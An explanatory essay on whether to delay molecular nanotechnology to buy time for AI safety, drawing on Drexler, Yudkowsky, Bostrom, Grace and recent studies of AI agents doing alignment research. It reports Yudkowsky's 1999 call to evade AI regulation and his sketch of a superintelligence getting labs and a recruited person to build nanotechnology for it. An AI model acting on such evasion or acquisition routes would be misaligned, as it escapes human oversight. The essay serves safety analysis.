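# Slowing dangerous technologies to buy time for AI safety: the case of molecular nanotechnology

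## Molecular nanotechnology and the idea of buying time

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build objects by using molecule-sized machines to place molecules exactly where a design requires. It is also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has developed it yet. Since the 1980s, its supporters have expected it to transform medicine, computing and industry, and some of them have also warned that it could end human life. One response is to buy time by delaying the technology and using the extra years to prepare. Later writers linked this idea to artificial intelligence (AI) because they thought the most important preparation was learning to make very capable AI safe.

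### Ordinary and molecular nanotechnology

Most nanotechnology does not involve molecular machines that build things. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines the field in *About Nanotechnology* as understanding and controlling matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition includes carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that can move single atoms. Materials often behave differently at that size. Some become stronger, conduct heat better, react more readily or change colour. Proposals to slow nanotechnology would not restrict this broader work. When Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, investigated the field as a possible source of global catastrophe, it knew of arguments that molecular nanotechnology could cause one, but no such arguments about the ordinary kind.

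Chemists stir molecules together with little control over which parts collide. If a lumpy molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring will seldom replace one particular hydrogen with something else. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a machine that could, which he called an assembler. It would follow instructions on a molecular tape to hold the workpiece, bring a small reactive molecule against the chosen spot, let the bond form, and move on to the next spot.

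The ribosome, the protein-making machine in living cells, is a little like an assembler. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. But a ribosome handles only amino acids, adds them only to the end of a chain, and produces a loosely folded protein. An assembler would work with a wide range of molecules, attach them wherever the design required, and make hard materials such as diamond. Drexler took the cell's machinery as evidence that molecular machines work and concluded that assemblers were feasible.

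Many scientists do not accept that last step. Ribosomes show that some molecular machines can build some molecules in water, but not that a rigid machine could build diamond at high speed. Open Philanthropy found no consensus on the question, and Britain's Royal Society was dismissive. In a review, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them to predict the speeds and error rates that a real system could reach.

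Drexler's design has also changed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he described a "nanofactory", a machine of desktop size or larger in which arrays of tiny, fixed devices guide molecules together and pass the pieces to bigger devices. Some specialists use "molecular nanotechnology" only for the small, mobile assemblers of his 1986 design and call the factory version "atomically precise manufacturing". The argument about delay applies to both, because both would be programmable and could make more of themselves.

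No assembler or nanofactory exists. In some of the closest laboratory work, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed carbon atoms two at a time, at a few degrees above absolute zero, in patterns of up to 18 atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026).

### Why copying matters

A single assembler would be too slow to be much use for making anything large enough to see. Drexler assumed that an assembler would work at a million atoms a second. He remarked that a fly contains about a million atoms for every second since the age of the early dinosaurs, so one assembler would need that long to build a fly. Making large things therefore takes a great many assemblers, and the cheapest way to get them is to have assemblers build more assemblers.

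Drexler estimated how fast an assembler could copy itself. One assembler arm might contain a million atoms. A complete self-copying machine, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a small computer, would contain fewer than 150 million, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin for error. He based the assembly speed on fast enzymes, which process almost a million molecules a second. Placing a billion atoms at a million a second would take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

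If only the original machine makes copies, one every 1,000 seconds, it makes 36 in ten hours (36,000 seconds). But each copy can also copy itself, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times, to 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion machines.

A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would have a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so 68 billion of them would weigh only about a milligram and a half. Thirty more doublings would multiply this by another billion. If the first machine started at noon, the machines would amount to a speck at ten in the evening and more than a tonne by half past six the next morning. In theory they would outweigh the Earth before the second day was over, though Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals feeding them would have run dry long before. Energy and waste heat would also limit their growth.

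Whoever builds the first working replicator could have large quantities of them within days, leaving policymakers and everyone else about that long to respond. The later design, the nanofactory, could also multiply quickly. Drexler estimated in 2015 that a metre-sized nanofactory, given enough power and cooling, could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds.

### The dangers people have in mind

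Factories that can build more factories would let a state, or perhaps a small group, develop new weapons and mass-produce them from common materials with little existing industry. Self-copying machines might spread uncontrolled and consume living matter, a scenario called grey goo or global ecophagy. Molecular manufacturing could also make computing power so cheap and plentiful that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

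Grey goo is the most famous of these and now probably the least important to the argument. In 1986 Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that the world could not risk certain kinds of accident. By 2015 he held that factory-style machinery has nothing to do with this scenario, and that someone would have to design runaway replicators deliberately. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit, thinks someone will probably try to make them eventually. But both men told Open Philanthropy that other risks are more likely and would come sooner.

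Drexler also discussed AI alongside nanotechnology from the start. In the chapter of his 1986 book that introduces grey goo, he warns that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, then discusses strategies for living with both technologies.

### AI safety work and the wish for more time

AI safety work is research and institution-building meant to ensure that powerful AI does what people intend and does not cause catastrophe. Around 2000, when the argument linking this work to nanotechnology took shape, one name for the goal was Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI that reliably benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so even if it develops far beyond human ability. People now usually call this aligned AI.

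People who want more time suspect that building powerful AI is getting easier faster than making it safe. Yudkowsky pictured this as two lines. The first marks how clever a research team has to be to build AI at all. It sinks as computers get faster, because teams can replace insight with brute force, and when it reaches the level of the best team in the field, that team succeeds. The second marks how clever a team has to be to work out how to make the AI Friendly. Yudkowsky expected this line to stay level, because the problem requires design and understanding, which faster computers don't supply. In 2001, he judged that the first line was still above the second, so anyone able to build AI could probably make it safe as well. Eventually the first line drops below the second, and a team can then build AI without being able to make it safe.

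Yudkowsky had no measurements behind either line. The level one is easy to doubt, since safety researchers may learn a good deal by experimenting on capable systems. Still, anyone who accepts the picture has a reason to want the lines to cross later, or the theory of safety to come sooner. Yudkowsky wanted the theory sooner. He warned that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make the problem any easier, and thought it best to build Friendly AI shortly after computers first allowed it. Even a supporter of delay has to grant part of his argument, because extra years help only if people spend them on safety work.

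Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that his field, nanotechnology, had no technical research agenda for safety comparable to AI's. He thought the best protection would be to build nanofactories that can make only a narrow range of products, and that preventing anyone from building other kinds was mainly a job for institutions. If he is right, time bought to prepare for nanotechnology would go mostly into treaties and controls, while time bought to prepare for AI would also have to produce a solution to an open technical problem.

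### Delay, moratorium, regulation, relinquishment

People who want to wait do not all ask for the same thing, and an objection that sinks one proposal can leave another untouched.

Delay means making a technology arrive later than it otherwise would, without banning it permanently. A government can delay a technology without announcing anything, for instance by declining to fund the field. A moratorium is an agreed halt to some activity until a stated date, condition or new decision. It may not produce delay, because if rivals outside the agreement carry on, the technology may arrive no later than it would have anyway.

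Regulation lets work continue but sets conditions on how people do it. As an example, Yudkowsky cited guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, which recommended that self-copying devices encrypt their blueprints so that any copying error would scramble the design. He thought it fairly easy to check whether a device followed this rule, but doubted that anyone could write a law for AI that a court could verify and that would also guarantee a safe system.

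Relinquishment, the most far-reaching option, means giving up a line of technology altogether. The term comes from Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who proposed this for self-replicating technologies in a magazine essay in 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, a form of regulation. Yudkowsky objected that relinquishing AI or molecular nanotechnology would mean stopping every party from ever developing it even once, and he saw no means of doing that. Opponents of cloning, by contrast, get most of what they want if cloning stays too rare to affect society.

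Delay is a more modest aim than relinquishment, and this objection weakens it less, because a delay that collapses after five years has still gained five years. Some defenders of waiting saw this difference early. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, *Keeping AI at bay*, one participant dismissed the word "relinquishment" and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready." But unless somebody can say what "ready" means, a delay may gradually become relinquishment, or it may end before anyone has finished preparing.

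### What to hold back

The proposal to buy time for AI safety comes in three forms, according to which technology its supporters would slow.

People who want to buy time for AI safety might hold back molecular nanotechnology until AI is safe. Nanotechnological weapons or replicators could wreck civilisation before anyone learned to build safe AI, and molecular computers could let people build powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe. In 2015, Drexler described arrays of billions of one-gigahertz processors, each a few cubic microns in size and drawing less than a microwatt, so that a billion of them would run on less than a kilowatt. He conservatively estimated that the power needed for a given amount of computation would fall about a millionfold. In Yudkowsky's view, this would make AI much easier to build.

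This form matters most if nanotechnology would otherwise come first. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology above 70%. No such catastrophe happened in those years. At the time, he proposed hurrying Friendly AI rather than slowing nanotechnology. Either policy could put AI first, but hurrying AI leaves less time for safety work, while supporters of delay want more.

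A second possibility is to hold back the inputs to AI, above all computing hardware. By the argument about the sinking line, faster chips allow less able teams to succeed, so slower progress in chips would keep those teams out for longer. Nobody would have to decide which AI research is dangerous, but the policy would burden everyone who uses computers, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky also objected that if computing slows while nanotechnology keeps its pace, nanotechnology may arrive before there is any trustworthy AI to help people cope with it. Supporters of slower chip progress therefore have reason to want slower nanotechnology too, especially since molecular manufacturing would itself bring an enormous advance in chips.

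Or they might hold back AI itself. This targets the danger directly and can in principle spare safety research, but its supporters have to say which AI work stops and which continues, and safety researchers may need the same systems that the halt is meant to prevent. Computers also keep improving during the halt, so when work resumes or someone breaks the halt, building AI takes less skill than it did at the start, while making it safe takes as much as before unless researchers have used the time well. Yudkowsky expected that even under a ban covering most of the world's nations, AI would come within reach of the countries that had not joined, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement.

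## Whether advanced AI or nanotechnology should come first

People who want to hold nanotechnology back until AI is safe need a reason to put AI first. Yudkowsky offered one in *Creating Friendly AI* that does not depend on which technology is more dangerous. He assumed that both will eventually arrive, so humanity has to get through both dangers. The better order then depends on whether getting through one makes the other easier.

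He thought many people never reach this comparison, because they recoil from any risk of extinction. Suppose one plan carries a 20% risk of extinction, while another has a 5% chance of avoiding the risk altogether and a 95% chance of carrying a 90% risk. The second plan leads to extinction more than 85% of the time, but it may sound better to someone who finds every such risk equally unacceptable.

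### Which success helps with the other danger

Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology partly by supplying trustworthy researchers. Yudkowsky imagined AIs of roughly human ability taking jobs in the field, where they would work eagerly on defences but refuse to design weapons. Defensive uses would then tend to arrive before offensive ones. A Friendly superintelligence might go further and police the technology.

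In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter drafted two years earlier, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no way in which nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier to develop. On this view, succeeding with AI first would give people help when nanotechnology arrives, while those who survived nanotechnology first would still have to face AI.

Nanotechnology's supporters usually hoped to build shields before anyone built weapons. Yudkowsky doubted they could, because a weapon generally takes less sophistication to build than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, people used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

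Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, also preferred that AI come first, but allowed an exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a human brain and run it as a computer program, which is called uploading. Someone who thinks an uploaded person would make a safer superintelligence than an artificial mind might therefore want nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky answered that a computer able to simulate a brain in such detail would have far more power than anyone needs to build AI, so somebody would probably build AI before the first upload was ready. This is a good reply to people who would simply wait for uploading, but a weaker one to people who would also restrain AI in the meantime.

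### What nanocomputers would change

Drexler estimated that molecular manufacturing would cut the power needed for a computation about a millionfold, which is equivalent to 20 doublings. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, chips were doubling in computing power every couple of years, so nanocomputers would have brought some forty years of progress nearly at once.

By Yudkowsky's picture of the sinking line, that would put AI within reach of much less able teams. He thought it would also change how they built it. People with modest computers have to design an AI, but with enormous ones they can use directed evolution, in which a computer generates huge numbers of candidate programs and keeps those that perform best. He expected Friendliness to be harder to achieve that way.

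Developing nanotechnology first would also change the race between careful and careless AI teams. As long as people had to design AI, Yudkowsky expected safety to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as everything else, so a careful team would lose little time. If computing became so plentiful that evolution did most of the designing, safety would be the largest task left for programmers, and a team that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. With still more computing power, someone might create AI by accident.

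AI has since developed in something like this way. Companies train large neural networks with vast amounts of computing power, and nobody writes the finished system line by line. Computing power has turned out to be a good substitute for insight, as he expected. But it may also help with safety, since researchers can use computers and capable models to study safety too.

Yudkowsky had once thought nanocomputers would help. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed designing a "brute-force" AI in advance, ready to run on nanocomputers as soon as they existed. He called this the most effective single strategy for coping if nanotechnology came first. A few years later, he still thought cheap computing would make AI easy to build, but he no longer thought this was good.

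### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how the argument works and where it fails. Suppose that each technology carries a 20% risk of ending civilisation if it arrives without help from the other, and that Friendly AI would cut the later risk from nanotechnology to 2%.

If AI comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving it and then a 98% chance of surviving nanotechnology, or 78% overall. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces a 20% risk from each technology, and its overall chance of survival falls to 64%. If nanocomputers also raise the risk from AI to 30%, the overall chance falls to 56%.

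| Order of arrival | Chance of surviving AI | Chance of surviving nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| Nanotechnology first | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Nanotechnology first, with cheap computing making AI riskier | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| AI first, but rushed | 65% | 98% | 64% |

In this example, developing AI first raises the chance of survival by 14 percentage points, although AI is exactly as dangerous as nanotechnology. AI first would still be the better order if AI were far more dangerous, provided that its danger were the same in either order. With a 90% risk from AI, the chance of survival is 9.8% with AI first and 8% with nanotechnology first. For this reason, Yudkowsky called it "logically beside the point" that he considered AI the safer of the two.

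But the danger may well depend on which technology comes first. A team racing to finish AI before somebody else finishes nanotechnology will probably take less care. If haste pushes the risk from AI above about 35%, as in the last row of the table, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. For someone who expects nanocomputers to raise the later AI risk to 30%, that threshold is about 43%.

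The more dangerous AI is, the less extra risk a rushed project can also add before it loses the benefit of going first. If the risk without rushing is 20%, rushing can add almost 15 percentage points. At 50% it can add about nine, and at 90% less than two. This argument therefore gives people who think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe little reason to rush it, though they may still want it to come before nanotechnology.

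Slowing nanotechnology would produce the same order without the rush. If AI researchers used the extra time to bring their own risk down to 10%, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 88%. But slowing nanotechnology would be difficult because many people would have to cooperate. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky observed that a small group can speed up a technology by itself, while slowing one down takes a majority of those involved and stopping it tends to take everyone.

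The 2% is the most doubtful number in the example because it depends on humanity coming out of the AI transition with a powerful ally. AI might instead be harmless but not much use against molecular weapons, or it might help attackers more than defenders. If AI raised the risk from nanotechnology to 30%, AI-first would yield only 56%, and it would be better to develop nanotechnology first. Michael Nielsen raises this possibility against Bostrom's version of the argument in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). A Friendly AI would refuse to help attackers, but Nielsen also points out that making one system safe does nothing about the systems enemies build. A figure as low as 2% is therefore most plausible if one Friendly AI gets far ahead of all the others.

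### Differential technological development

Bostrom turned this sort of reasoning into a general principle, which he named differential technological development. He started from the view that a feasible and lucrative technology is probably impossible to prevent. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with destructive self-copying machines one breach could be fatal. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of imperfect bans, and says the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

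Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He said they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons.

He also put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up, because it could advise governments and would accelerate nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Accelerating nanotechnology helps only if the defences speed up along with the replicators. If the replicators gain more, the dangerous period starts sooner and lasts longer.

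Nielsen suspects that few people today would count building superintelligence as an example of the principle. He wonders how much of this change reflects which worries are current. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and now the reverse is true. This ought to trouble anyone who uses the principle for long-range planning, because superintelligence has moved from the technologies to speed up to the technologies to slow down within about twenty years. Nielsen isn't sure of the new classification either. He now thinks it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, a prospect he finds unsettling.

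Simpler technologies are hard to classify too. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, because the country has less to fear from retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person change the climate for everyone. Nielsen advises continually reassessing which technologies belong on which list, and getting the assessments from several independent sources.

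The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, is more hopeful that the order in which technologies arrive can be changed, because much of it is accidental. He argues that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long ocean voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. But a better order is easier to spot afterwards than in advance. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

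Sandberg expects the principle to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger. For example, engineers can install quantum-resistant encryption before anyone has a quantum computer that can break older encryption. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. This is a problem for the argument that AI should come first, because superintelligence would be about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Sandberg describes that argument as still widely debated. He adds that some risks may be too much even for a superintelligence, since humans are superintelligent compared with most animals and are still caught off guard by their own inventions.

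Techniques for making AI safe fit his conditions much better, because they act on the dangerous technology itself. The principle therefore supports AI safety work more strongly than it supports building AI sooner.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it does not depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

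Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, while living in a world where many governments or groups have molecular weapons would be a state risk. If the chance of catastrophe in such a world were 1% a year, it would add up to about 18% over twenty years. A superintelligence that could end the danger would then be worth having early, and Bostrom argued that this might hold even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology. He preferred that superintelligence come before advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would face its dangers and then those of superintelligence as well.

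Bostrom noted that this case for speed assumes that developing superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. If preparation makes it safer, waiting may be better. He also held that the date superintelligence arrives could matter less than whether it comes before or after other dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology.

Nobody has molecular weapons yet, so the state risk they would create has not begun. Delaying nanotechnology would keep that risk from beginning, so AI researchers would not need to hurry because of it. Other state risks, such as nuclear war, would continue during the delay.

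### The forecast of 1999

Before he worked out the ordering argument, Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion because he thought time was short. In January 1999 he posted *Major Technologies* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He forecast "a major storm" within 15 years unless somebody achieved a "quick kill" in AI. He expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive, and thought the most likely ways for the world to end were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology.

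In March he forecast a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, by which he meant a war with nanotechnological weapons. His most optimistic date for a superintelligent AI was 2006, and his most realistic was 2020. Nanotechnology would therefore come first either way, by three years on the earliest dates and by at least five on the realistic ones. So he set out to speed up AI. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005.

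Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology rested on little evidence. He took a magazine's report that Drexler expected it in 2015, combined it with other experts' guesses, and adjusted the result for recent news. He was 95% sure that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, even though nobody knew how to build it. He gave even odds that it would arrive by 2012, and soon moved that date to 2010 or earlier. In the same document, he admitted that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long they would take, and that he had trouble picturing how the world would slide into war.

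The deadline also lowered his standards for AI. He wrote that people could not be at all picky about what kind of superintelligence they got. He wanted his supporters to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. This approach would have had some merit if his dates had been right. But they were wrong, and a project that succeeded on these terms would have taken the full risk of AI to avoid a catastrophe that was not imminent.

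At least one member of the list, den Otter (1999), told Yudkowsky in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that he was overestimating the danger of nanotechnology, which den Otter called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimating that of superintelligence. Den Otter's motive was self-interested. He wanted to delay superintelligence, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and to wait out the danger on Mars. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to den Otter's view of which danger is greater, and now thinks AI will very probably kill everyone.

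In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel treats the failed forecast as evidence of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and finds it strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present warnings about AI. He concedes that he cherry-picked his examples. One critic replied that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, and that others should look to them for ideas worth taking seriously and pay less attention to their exact probabilities.

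That is a reasonable way to treat Yudkowsky's early work on nanotechnology. The failure of the forecast defeats the case for haste, which depended on its dates, but does not affect the test for which technology should come first, because that test contains no dates.

### Whether AI would bring nanotechnology anyway

Slowing today's nanotechnology research may seem pointless if a superintelligence could quickly develop the technology by itself. Yudkowsky believed it could, and in 2001 he expected a Friendly superintelligence to start by building nanotechnology by whatever route took the least time and material.

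In his 2006 draft of the later chapter, Yudkowsky sketched such a route through biology. The AI would first learn to predict how chains of amino acids fold into proteins, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It would then order the molecules from commercial laboratories and find a person willing to mix them. The mixture would form a crude device that followed instructions, as a ribosome does, and the AI would use it to build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week once the AI could solve protein folding, which would feel like some 19,000 years to a mind that thought a million times faster than a human. He offered the plan as one possibility and assumed that a cleverer mind would find a better one.

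Protein folding has since turned out to be a much smaller step than it appears in the plan. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. No one has built an assembler in the years since, which shows that folding was not the main obstacle. Predicting the shape of a given protein is a different problem from finding a protein that does a given job, and a molecular machine would need many such parts working together. AlphaFold's record does not refute Yudkowsky's scenario, because he was writing about a mind far beyond human ability, and AlphaFold cannot make plans or order supplies.

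Researchers have also begun to use AI on the design problem. Specialised models can design new proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, but many of the designs fail in laboratory tests.

Binding is among the simpler things a protein can do. An assembler would also have to position what it held and release it, repeatedly. If a device needed only ten new parts, and each design had a 10% chance of working, the chance that all ten would work at the first attempt would be one in ten billion. Engineers could avoid this problem by testing each part separately, and would then need only about ten designs per part on average. But they would have to make and measure those designs, so the pace of laboratory work would limit the pace of the project.

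How much a superintelligence could shorten this work depends on how many experiments it could replace with calculation. If theory and simulation much better than Drexler's could predict how fast and how accurately real molecular machines would work, most of the trial and error would disappear. If not, even a superintelligence would have to build machines, see how they failed and try again, though it could run many experiments in parallel. A week looks too short for this, but a few years does not look impossible.

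In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how physical industry might catch up with fast-improving software. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Nanotechnology would come last, with machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. If they are right, advanced AI will arrive before nanotechnology without anyone having to arrange it.

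Slowing today's laboratories would then do little to keep nanotechnology out of a world that already had superintelligence. It would also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, though having to use cruder tools might slow one down for a while. A delay can make nanotechnology less likely to come first, but that is already not very likely. AI has advanced enormously since 1999, while some of the laboratory work closest to an assembler still places carbon atoms two at a time. Nanotechnology is therefore now a weak reason to hurry AI, even for those who want AI to arrive before more dangerous technologies.

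The worked example leaves out a harder case. AI might become good enough to speed up the design of molecular machines before anyone can trust it, or before it can defend against what people build with it. Nanotechnology would then arrive after powerful AI but before Friendly AI, and people would face the danger without Friendly AI's help. To prevent that, they would have to hold back the use of AI in designing molecular machines, and slowing the laboratories that move atoms by hand would make little difference.

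## How extra years could make AI safer

If nanotechnology gives AI researchers little reason to hurry, the case for waiting depends on how they would use the time. They would have to spend it on safety and work on problems that extra years can help solve, and their results would have to reach whoever builds the dangerous systems.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that even a year or two of delay could be very valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Relations between rival countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when evidence about covid accumulated. A campaign that wins one year of delay might therefore win more. Grace pointed out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people need to use only a tiny part of it well.

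That figure makes delay look better than it is, because hardly any of those people work on AI safety. If a thousand do, a year's delay yields a thousand person-years of research. A funder could get the same amount by paying another thousand people for a year, without delaying anything. Apart from the chance that politics will improve, delay has a special advantage only for work that extra people cannot speed up.

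### Work that hiring cannot speed up

Suppose a safety programme would take today's researchers ten years. Six of those years are spent on work that could be divided among more researchers, such as testing many different models. In the other four, each step depends on the result of the one before. With *n* times as many researchers, the programme takes 4 + 6/*n* years. Doubling the field cuts it to seven years and a tenfold increase cuts it to 4.6, but hiring more researchers can never cut it below four.

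Doubling the number of safety researchers would be enough to finish the programme in time if dangerous AI were seven years away, but no amount of hiring would be enough if it were three years away. In that case, even with twice as many researchers, finishing the programme would require delaying dangerous AI by four years.

Theoretical work tends to be slow because one result builds on another. Institutions also tend to develop slowly, since governments have to negotiate a treaty before they can find out whether the others keep to it. An experiment to see how an AI system behaves over a year of use takes a year, however many people work on it. Hiring more researchers takes time too, because they may need a few years of training before they can contribute much.

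Even good research can go unused if developers find the method too expensive or have moved on to a kind of AI that it doesn't fit. Much of Yudkowsky's early advice on Friendly AI, for example, has no obvious application to how companies now train neural networks.

### Early or late

A pause gives researchers more time with AI systems at the level of capability AI has reached when the pause begins. Those systems are fairly weak if it starts early and just short of dangerous if it starts late.

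Grace lists the case for slowing later among the objections to slowing AI now. Safety research may go better when researchers can study more advanced AI, and the total amount of slowing available may be limited. A company two years ahead of its competitors, for example, can stop for two years before they catch up, but only once. It would do best to save this "slowing budget" for when an extra month would help most. Going fast until then might even be safer, if steady progress makes it harder for one developer to leap ahead and easier for everyone to judge how powerful the latest systems are. Grace thought these considerations could favor either side, and knew of no analysis that settled the question.

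The long time needed to develop theory and build institutions is a better argument for starting that work early than for pausing early. A ten-year programme that begins today gains one year from a one-year pause, whether the pause comes next year or in year eight. The exception is work that a late pause depends on. Governments cannot enforce a halt without trained inspectors, so if they are far from ready, they need the extra time beforehand.

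The budget may also not be fixed. A company uses up its lead by waiting, but political support for a pause could grow during the pause, as Grace hoped, or collapse if people decide that an early halt was a false alarm.

Anyone who plans to pause late has to recognise when to stop. If developers stop a year too late, the dangerous system already exists, which is worse than spending an extra year studying less informative systems. The less sure they are of the timing, the earlier they should stop. The value of a late pause therefore depends partly on how much safety work advanced AI makes possible and partly on whether people can still tell what such systems are doing. There is now some evidence on both.

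### What AI agents can do with a few days

More advanced AI could help with safety by doing safety research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce these failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

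Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, chose one to try, and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before they tried again. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

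The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test would close half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one test, so an agent couldn't succeed by training the model for a single test.

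For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Its benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, it reduced the failures without eliminating them. In repeat runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the failures, and on every one the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans had one attempt and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, which favours lucky scores. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea. They also cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the humans.

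Work that agents can do in a weekend does not justify delaying AI by a year. The case for delay is stronger for the harder failures that Chen and colleagues describe, which might appear only when an AI works on a task for days. When five agents make about 150 attempts between them, each completes about 30 rounds, learning from each round before starting the next. If a round took three days, 30 rounds would take three months, and adding agents would not shorten any round. The researchers worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

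They also tried using an existing model to correct a stronger one, which is closer to what a developer would do in a late pause. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set brought the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. This is encouraging for people who would pause late, but only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

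### Choosing what to work on

Much safety research has no metric to improve, so somebody has to judge which projects deserve the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgment. An AI model wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues picked 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

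The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Guessing would match their choice in 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would match it in 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may be no better than guessing.

Humans are not very reliable judges of research either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 68%, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. If AI agents ran the experiments during a pause, people would still have to choose which ones to run, and they would need time to argue about the choices.

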